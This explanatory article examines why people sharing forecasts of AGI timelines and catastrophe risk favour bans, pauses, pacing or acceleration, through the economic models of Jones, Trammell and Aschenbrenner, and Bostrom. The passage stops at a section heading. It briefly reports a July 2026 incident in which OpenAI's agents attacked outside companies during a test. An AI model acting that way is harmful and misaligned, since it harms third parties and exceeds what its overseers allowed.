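# Why people who share a forecast of transformative AI give opposite policy advice

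## The shared forecast and the choices it leaves open

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of it mostly concern two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Many people who build or study AI expect AGI within a few years and see a real chance that it ends in disaster. Yet some of them want governments to prohibit superintelligence, or at least slow its arrival, while others want it sooner.

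People often disagree about AI policy for the simpler reason that their forecasts differ. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* contrasts two guesses from 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen thought AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), saw a 15% chance that by 2030 some AI would be able to enclose the sun in solar collectors. People with such different expectations would be unlikely to agree on regulation.

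Two people can share a forecast and want opposite policies without either making an arithmetic mistake. Suppose Vera and Tom both expect AGI in 2029 and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Vera wants governments to delay AGI, while Tom wants it as early as possible.

Real disputes come close to this one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, call such a risk "unacceptable", and propose a halt that could last decades. They also cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. Anthropic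 builds some of the world's most capable models, and Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What the two numbers measure

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and it means little until the forecaster defines the milestone. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in this year's State of AI Report without defining it. The expert panel LEAP defines its milestone as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human costs. Its median date is 2050. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a different milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human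 researchers working without AI. All of them now think it will probably come in 2027.

A catastrophe probability, often called p(doom), is the estimated chance that advanced AI kills most people or permanently removes human control. Published figures differ in the outcomes, time frames and conditions they cover. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% in September 2026. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task. That question set no deadline and included outcomes about as bad as extinction.

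Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger agreed about the danger, conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and said the company was trying its best.

Even if people agreed perfectly on definitions, a date and a risk estimate would not settle policy, because each describes one possible future and giving policy advice requires comparing at least two. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it predicts what happens if nobody takes Vera's advice. Tom and Vera can therefore both accept the date.

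The 10% risk also leaves the choice open, because the case for waiting depends on how far waiting would lower it. If a year of extra safety research would cut the risk to 7%, Vera has a strong case. If the risk comes from a problem that nobody will solve in a year, she loses most of her case, which would be nearly as weak if the risk were 30%. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks developers and governments can change the odds.

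People can change their minds about how much extra time would reduce the risks of AI while remaining just as afraid of them. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also attributes his change of advice to the speed at which AI now helps to build its successors, and to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies during a test.

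### From ban to acceleration

The strictest advice is to ban building superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for a ban that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues turn the idea into a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

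A pause is a temporary stop to the development of more capable models, and its supporters disagree about when it should start and end. In *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed a 2023 debate about pausing and described several proposals. An open letter that year had called for a six-month pause, starting immediately. A "surgical" pause would start just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most informative models to study, and would last slightly less time than the careful developers' lead over their rivals. A regulatory pause would last until governments had an agency able to inspect new models. According to Alexander, everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse.

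Pacing means continuing development at a deliberately slower rate. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made a more modest request, for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, so that the option exists.

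Acceleration covers any policy that aims to bring advanced AI sooner or to stop others from slowing it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Second Thoughts quotes, wants the United States and its allies to race to powerful AI and then negotiate from overwhelming strength.

These positions overlap, and people move between them. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman is a leading proponent of acceleration, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but after the July incident he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Advice can also combine speed and delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

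### The delay test

A common yardstick helps in comparing such advice. The one below, the delay test, is this reference's own device and comes from none of the authors discussed. A year's delay is worth it when

> (reduction in catastrophe probability from a year's delay × value at stake) > (loss from a year without advanced AI) + (added chance that a less careful developer takes the lead × the loss if it does).

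The simplest unit is lives. Let the value at stake be the 8 billion people now alive, and count a permanent loss of human control as if everyone had died. Suppose a year of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. One percent of 8 billion is 80 million, so the delay saves 80 million lives on average. It also means another year of ordinary deaths, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The test counts all of these deaths against the delay, assuming that advanced AI would have prevented every one. If there is no rival, the delay saves more lives than it loses, so the test favors Vera's position.

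If the year lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, the gain drops to 40 million lives, the loss stays at 62 million, and Tom is right. The gain and loss are equal at 0.78 of a percentage point, which is the average person's chance of dying in an ordinary year.

A rival developer can defeat Vera's case even if the year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by a full percentage point. Suppose the delay adds five percentage points to the chance that a less careful developer takes the lead, and that this developer's system would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe, compared with 10% for the careful one. The extra five points of risk amount to 400 million expected deaths, and 5% of that is 20 million. This brings the expected deaths from the delay to 82 million, more than the 80 million it would prevent.

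These figures are too rough for a margin of 2 million to be meaningful. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths and 8.2 billion people for 2025, and with those numbers speed wins by 83 million to 82 million. More importantly, even a small disagreement can reverse the advice. Vera and Tom agree on the 10%, but they can still end up on opposite sides if they disagree about whether a year of safety work cuts it by a whole percentage point or half of one, which no experiment has measured.

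The assumption that AI would prevent every death favors Tom. Vera's case is stronger if AI would never prevent some of these deaths. If it would prevent only half, a year's delay means 31 million more deaths, and even a delay that lowers the risk by only half a point is worthwhile. Slow clinical trials hardly help her case. If cures follow AGI by ten years, delaying AGI from 2029 to 2030 delays the cures from 2039 to 2040, and a year's worth of people still die in between.

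Other dangers make delaying AI riskier. Alexander puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thinks a world without AI has a more than 50% chance of ending in ruin or steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered pathogens. Spread evenly, a 50% chance over a hundred years comes to about 0.7% a year, close to the ordinary death rate. But Alexander expects these dangers to take a few generations to reach crisis level, so they are a strong reason to oppose an indefinite ban and only a weak reason to oppose a short pause.

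The benefit of each extra year of delay might also shrink over time. The first year might gain two points and the sixth only a tenth of a point, because researchers solve the easier problems first. Someone who applies the test year by year could then support a two-year pause and oppose a twenty-year ban without changing their forecast.

People can also disagree about how much is at stake. The figure of 8 billion reflects a person-affecting view, which judges policy by its effects on people who already exist. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too, so the loss from extinction is far greater than 8 billion lives, and a very small reduction in risk can justify a long wait. (Bostrom has written from both standpoints, in 2003 and in 2026.) A narrower view favors taking more risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* says that accepting a risk of a few percent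 may be rational for humanity, and warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

### Discounting and risk aversion

So far a year of life has counted the same whether someone lives it now or in the thirtieth century. A discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than earlier ones, changes that. It also brings in a benefit of delay that the worked example could ignore. If a launch today had a 10% chance of killing everyone, waiting a year would give everyone one more year alive in that 10% of cases, which is an average gain of 800 million years of life.

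How many lives 800 million years equal depends on how much a whole life is worth. Bostrom estimates that people would live about 1,400 years if AI held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that length, 800 million years equal little more than half a million lives. At a discount rate of 3%, though, 1,400 future years are worth only about 33 present ones, because years after the first century or so count for almost nothing. The same 800 million years then equal about 24 million lives. Adding the 40 million from the half-point year gives 64 million, which is enough to favor delay where the undiscounted total was not.

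Discounting does not always help Vera. If life after AI would be much better than life now, waiting postpones the better years for everyone who would have survived the launch, and an impatient person minds that delay more. Bostrom finds that if the gap in quality of life is large enough, a higher discount rate favors an earlier launch.

Risk aversion means preferring a safer prospect to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. In the half-point case, the 40 million lives saved are an average of a 0.5% chance of saving all 8 billion people and a 99.5% chance of saving nobody, while the 62 million deaths from the delay are close to certain. Vera can see the delay as insurance, accepting a sure loss to reduce the chance of ruin. People routinely buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. If she counts each death in a universal catastrophe as equal to 1.6 ordinary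 deaths, the gain rises from 40 million to 64 million, which is enough to outweigh the 62 million deaths. To be consistent, she must apply the same weight to the risk from the careless rival, so risk aversion doesn't justify a delay that raises the overall chance of catastrophe.

### The choice of cases

The following sections cover cases in which the forecasts are close but the advice differs. The cases include economic models as well as authors, companies and governments. They exclude people whose forecasts already explain their advice, such as a LEAP panelist who expects AGI around 2050 and therefore sees no hurry.

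Similar forecasts can still differ, and some observers doubt that the two sides share a forecast at all. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that the disagreement over risk and policy is "secretly still mostly about timelines".

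## Charles Jones's growth model: how much risk is worth taking

Real people rarely share a forecast exactly, but in a model an economist can give two hypothetical people the same forecast and change only their values. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model that allows this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. The *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and doesn't say whether to stop AI. He wants to know which assumptions change how much risk is worth taking.

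### When to switch the AI off

A planner decides on everyone's behalf how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. For each year it runs, consumption per person grows by g, which Jones sets at 10% (the United States has managed about 2% a year for the past 150 years). Each year also carries a probability δ, at first 1%, that the AI kills everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume the same amount forever after. The planner picks the T that maximizes

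> e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT).

The first term is the probability of survival. N is the population, ρ is the discount rate, and u(c) is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of consuming c. Today's consumption is c₀, and being dead has a utility of zero. N and ρ multiply the gains and losses equally, so they don't affect the choice here, although the discount rate can reverse the result of the delay test.

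Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

> δ × v(c) < g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 by standard estimates and average consumption is about $40,000. The first year of AI therefore costs 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and brings 10% growth, so the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption. The planner stops when v(c) has climbed from 6 to 10, which is g divided by δ.

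### The curvature of utility

How long that climb takes depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value for someone who already has a lot. Jones uses a standard function with constant relative risk aversion. Someone with this kind of utility who refuses to bet a tenth of her consumption at certain odds would still refuse if she were ten times richer. A single number, γ, sets the curvature:

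> u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. Jones adjusts it so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, whatever the value of γ.

If today's $40,000 counts as 1 unit of consumption, utility today is 6 for both γ = 1 (log utility) and γ = 2. With log utility, doubling consumption to $80,000 raises utility to 6.69, and doubling it again raises it to 7.39. Every doubling adds the same amount, so utility has no upper limit. With γ = 2, the first doubling raises utility to 6.5 and the second to 6.75, and utility never exceeds 7, however much consumption grows.

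Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk are as follows.

| Curvature | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The log planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. Survivors have a utility of 10 after 40 years, and a 67% chance of 10 averages 6.7, which beats a certain 6 without the gamble. For the γ = 2 planner, the survivors' utility is only 6.98, so the same gamble averages 4.7 and she rejects it. The planners agree about growth, the risk and what a year of life is worth today. But if a government ran the AI for 20 years, the log planner would say it had stopped too early, while the γ = 2 planner would say it had been reckless.

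The forecast still matters. If the yearly risk is 2%, the risk in the first year is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the gain is 10%, so none of these planners ever switches the AI on. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the time the log planner runs the AI from 40 years to zero, and nobody can measure that risk to within one percentage point.

Wealth matters too, because life is worth fewer years of consumption to someone who consumes little. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American would never run the AI, but someone who consumes half as much would run it for more than five years and accept a total extinction risk of 10%. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones made the related point that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

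Economists haven't settled which curvature is right. Jones finds values of 1 or less unappealing, because a planner with such a value would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a chance at infinite consumption. But standard estimates often lie between 1 and 2, and in this model, varying the curvature within that range accounts for most of the difference between 40 years and 4.5 years.

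### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model is closer to the case of Vera and Tom, who both expect a 10% chance of catastrophe. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and all of the extinction risk comes at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which launching is still worthwhile.

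| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Suppose Tom has nearly log utility and Vera is more risk-averse, with a γ of 2. If AI only makes people richer, Tom would launch it at a 10% risk of extinction. Vera would refuse, even if it made everyone infinitely rich. If AI also halves the death rate, both would launch it at that risk.

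Vera changes her mind because she is already close to the ceiling on what consumption can do for her. By her reckoning, faster growth makes the future only 5% more valuable. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and together with the growth it makes the future 41% more valuable. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as being "in the same units", since both change how much life people get. (Bostrom also applies curvature to years of life, so that each added year counts for less.)

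Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths also mean a larger population, and the planner counts everyone's welfare. This makes the acceptable risk very sensitive to discounting. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't change death rates, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

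The 91% figure depends heavily on the planner discounting the longer-lived future by only 0.05% a year after allowing for births and deaths, which makes that future's total value enormous. In a simpler example with constant births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%. Either way, caring more about the future can make someone more or less willing to accept the risk from AI, depending on what she expects AI to do for health.

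### Growth without AI and time for safety work

Jones's first model assumes that growth stops when the AI is off and that waiting cannot make the AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden 2024), an extension of Jones's paper, relaxes both assumptions.

Houlden first assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, so switching AI off gives up less growth. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the extinction risk the planner accepts from about 31% to 14%. In another, the planner no longer runs the AI at all. The effect is smaller when AI brings much faster growth.

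Jones then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI growth of 30% a year. The pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or safety work achieves the larger reduction. It raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27% in the best case, with losses of around 0.4% in the cases where it lowers welfare.

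The less cautious planner benefits more from a pause because a safer AI is worth more to someone who intends to use it for longer. At 30% growth and a 1% risk, Jones's original rule has the log planner run the AI for 80 years and the γ = 2 planner for only five. People who fear AI most may therefore gain little from a short pause if they would rather shut the AI down soon anyway.

Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, assuming that the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% with each year of waiting. In the original results, the best choice was often not to pause, though in one case the best pause lasted 13 years and brought the yearly risk down to 0.27%. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which sometimes chose a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases where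 the original code had given no pause.

If no pause was better than a short one in those cases, a brief pause would do harm even though a long one would help. Someone who applied the delay test one year at a time would reject the first year and never discover that a ten-year pause was worthwhile.

### Paying for a lower risk

Society can reduce the risk from AI by spending money as well as by delaying it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person.

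The right amount to spend also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and unlimited spending could remove half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That figure for spending counts only people who are already alive, and it rises to 29.5% if they also care about one future generation as large as their own. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a Covid-19 mortality risk of about 0.3%.

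Jones then ran 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find a case for large safety spending, and in some of their scenarios people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

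Tom can support this spending as easily as Vera can, since it doesn't require anyone to wait. They disagree again if safety researchers need time more than money, a distinction that Jones's spending model doesn't include.

### Faster growth as protection

Jones's planner can switch the AI off and live in perfect safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the advocate of racing to powerful AI, object that the world already contains dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. They argue that stopping technological progress would leave people exposed to these dangers forever, and that even a small yearly risk eventually makes disaster almost certain.

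Suppose a society has to pass through a stage of technology in which it runs a 0.1% risk of destroying itself each year. If the stage lasts a century, the total risk is about 10%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 5%. Growth also makes people rich enough to give up some consumption for safety, so the yearly risk can rise at first and later fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have found similar ones for pollution.

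The benefit of speed is modest in their own worked example. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival from 65% to about 65.7%. At that rate, a year's delay lowers the chance by only 0.07 percentage points, and safety work that cut the risk from AI by 0.1 points would more than make up for it.

Their argument also applies to technology as a whole. They warn that speeding up some technologies without the ones that protect against them can make survival less likely, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to accelerate AI alone. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* nevertheless uses their paper to argue for faster AI.

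The argument weakens further if the danger lies in developing each new technology rather than in living with it. In Jones's first model, reaching a given level of consumption carries the same total risk at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, without a policy response, doubling the speed of development lowers total risk if yearly risk less than doubles, and raises it if yearly risk more than doubles. People who want to pace AI in effect expect yearly risk to more than double, because rushed developers have less time to test each model.

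A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Like Alexander's worry about engineered pathogens, this finding is a stronger argument against permanent stagnation than against a delay of a year or two.

### Extra weight on the worst case

Curvature makes a planner cautious because extra wealth does her little good. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed another source of caution, a rule that lets people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. A person using this rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. A cautious person might square the chance, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%.

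If Jones's log planner squares her survival probability, her 67% chance of surviving the 40-year run counts as 45%, and 45% of 10 is 4.5, less than the 6 she already has. Squaring the probability is the same as doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, and at 2% she never switches the AI on. She would give the same advice as someone who forecasts twice the risk, so an observer who saw only the advice could easily mistake her attitude to risk for pessimism about AI.

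Extra weight on the worst case favors caution in Jones's model because extinction is the worst outcome the model includes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a worse one, a billion years in which most people suffer terribly. In his example, this future has a probability of one in 10 million, and an equally long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000. Ordinary expected utility favors preventing extinction because the happy future is a hundred times likelier. The squaring rule reduces the happy future's weight to one in 10 billion and doubles the miserable future's weight to one in 5 million, so a cautious person could prefer to hasten extinction.

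Pettigrew notes that many readers will take this as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind the argument, but he stays agnostic. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) that even a very risk-averse person might do better to work directly on the dangers that future people will face. Risk aversion therefore supports delaying AI only if delay makes the worst outcome less likely, whichever outcome that is.

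### One planner, no rivals and a constant risk

No one has the control over AI that Jones gives the planner in his model. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in a 2020 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's argument, raised an objection that applies to both models: they treat policy on extinction risk as a single decision by the whole world. In the slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones acknowledges that AI labs do not take into account the risks they impose on everyone else. A lab can therefore run its AI for longer than its own staff would want the world to. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to subsidize safety.

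A rival changes the calculation even for a planner who cares about everyone. Suppose the γ = 2 planner gives up all the growth if she stops, but a competitor carries on, so stopping removes only a fifth of the 1% yearly risk. Under Jones's rule, she should now stop after 20 years instead of 4.5, because stopping prevents less of the risk, even though she fears extinction as much as before. In models with several competitors, the rival can also react to what she does.

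The assumption that the yearly risk is constant matters just as much. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year while the AI is running, perhaps because researchers learn from it, the γ = 2 planner never stops the AI and accepts a total risk of a little over 9%. If the risk instead rises by 10% a year as the AI grows more capable, she stops it after 2.4 years.

Houlden assumes the risk falls during a pause. If it falls only while researchers study a running AI, the planner gains nothing by waiting.

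## Nick Bostrom in 2003 and 2026: whose lives count and how time is discounted

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has twice worked out the best timing for advanced technology and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In 2003 he found that a small gain in humanity's chance of survival would justify an enormous delay. In 2026 he found that people alive today would often do best to accept a sizable risk of extinction and get superintelligence soon. The conclusions differ mainly because of whose lives he counts. A more optimistic forecast doesn't explain the change, because the 2026 result holds even for people who are very pessimistic about AI.

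On the impersonal view, a future with more happy people is better, even if none of those people exists yet. On the person-affecting view, an event can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who is never born misses nothing. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills 8 billion people, but the absence of people for billions of years afterward adds nothing to the loss.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

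In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom first estimates how many people the universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling them.

Reducing the risk of extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A year's delay wastes one of those years, while extinction wastes all of them. If the usable future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom puts the acceptable delay for that gain at over 10 million years. He advises utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, to "minimize existential risk", meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of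 humanity's potential.

On this view, a year's delay passes the delay test if it lowers the risk by at least one ten-millionth of a percentage point. When the test counts only people now alive, the delay must lower the risk by at least 0.78 percentage points. Vera and Tom could therefore agree on everything about AI and still differ by a factor of nearly 8 million in how much risk reduction they require from a year's delay.

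The 10-million-year figure depends on treating a life in the far future as equal to a life now. Bostrom says his argument can accommodate some discounting, but it doesn't hold at an ordinary constant rate. If future lives count for 1% less each year, raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% is worth a delay of only about 13 months. Someone who takes the impersonal view and discounts at 1% would thus give much the same advice about a one-year delay as someone who counts only the living and doesn't discount.

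*Astronomical Waste* also outlines the 2026 argument. In its last section, Bostrom asks what someone with a person-affecting view should do. If nobody alive today will live to see the settlement of space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He puts that loss in the same range as world poverty and disease, so preventing extinction is very important but not the only thing that matters. But if there is even a 1% chance that some people alive today will survive that long, they have a great deal to gain from technology that arrives in time to save them. They should then care about speed as well as safety, and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, includes the same point.

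Bostrom argues that a person-affecting view need not count the people who will be alive in 2150, because nearly any large policy changes which sperm fertilizes which egg. A ban on AI and a race to build it would lead to different people in 2150, so neither policy would make any particular one of them better or worse off.

### When a launch raises life expectancy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* began circulating in February 2026. In it, Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He instead compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ordinary mortality.

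His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, the figure is Bostrom's 1,400 years, which assumes a death rate of about 0.07% a year. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

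The general rule uses death rates. If people die at a constant yearly rate m, they live another 1/m years on average. Let m₀ be the death rate before AGI (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. A launch then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

> x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after AGI is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life without improving its quality, the limit falls to 33%.

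The limit also depends on everyone getting the treatment. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, objected that billionaires might keep life extension for themselves. If only 1% of people lived to 1,400 and everyone else got the usual 40 years, the average would be under 54 years and the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 25%.

Another commenter objected that the 97% figure seems to permit mass killing. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the same rule would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The commenter added that this deal is better than Bostrom's gamble for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, since 3% of humanity could rebuild, while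 a failed launch would leave nobody.

Bostrom replied that a launch at a 97% risk would raise life expectancy under the simple model's assumptions, but that this doesn't show the risk is acceptable, because the model leaves out fairness and the possibility that extra years become less valuable as lives get longer. He also thought there might be moral reasons to treat a lottery that involves killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes were the same. His reply is sensible, but it means the 97% figure has little bearing on policy.

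### Waiting for safer AI

Launching now and never launching are rarely the only options. In Bostrom's next model, safety researchers reduce the risk by a fixed fraction each year. For example, a 10% yearly reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. But people continue to die during the delay. The table shows the length of delay that would give people alive today the most years of life.

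| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting longer makes sense as long as the drop in risk is greater than the chance of dying in the meantime and missing a launch that would have succeeded (less a small allowance for the extra time spent alive). With some algebra, this becomes a threshold. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

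> (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, about 0.105 for a 10% yearly reduction.

The threshold explains why very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. If the initial risk is 50% and researchers reduce it by 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, so the world is already below it. Waiting would achieve so little that people might as well launch while they are alive to benefit. If the reduction is 90% a year, the threshold is about 1%, but the risk falls that far in under two years. The wait is longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. At 10% a year, the threshold is 19%, and the risk takes more than nine years to reach it.

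Vera and Tom's 10% risk falls between two columns of the table. In Bostrom's model, they should launch at once unless safety work reduces the risk by about a fifth each year, or two percentage points in the first year. This is much stricter than the delay test, which requires 0.78 of a point, because the model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, when the actual figure is 0.78%. The model also gives everyone the same chance of dying this year regardless of age, although most real deaths are among the old.

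This simplification makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are. With today's death rate in the formula, a 10% initial risk justifies waiting if safety work reduces it by about 6% a year. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still far longer than eight months.

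### Which deaths count as the cost of waiting

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Binder posted in 2021, has a similar structure but counts a different harm from delay. It distinguishes state risk, which builds up while humanity remains in its present condition, from transition risk, which humanity runs once, when it launches superintelligence. State risk covers dangers to the whole species, such as an engineered pandemic. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

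For example, suppose that these other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year. Someone who wants only to maximize humanity's chance of survival should wait about 22 years, until the AI risk is a little under 1%. With the same forecast for AI, Bostrom's 2026 model favors launching immediately. The two calculations are nearly the same, except that only Bostrom's counts it as a loss when someone dies of cancer during the wait.

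Tom and Vera are probably the clearest example of how moral views can lead people with the same forecast to support different policies. Tom counts all deaths as a downside of waiting, while Vera counts only the chance that everyone dies.

Binder's post also warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A selfish developer will launch once the danger to himself is tolerable, and better techniques could make him launch sooner.

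### Impatience can favor either side

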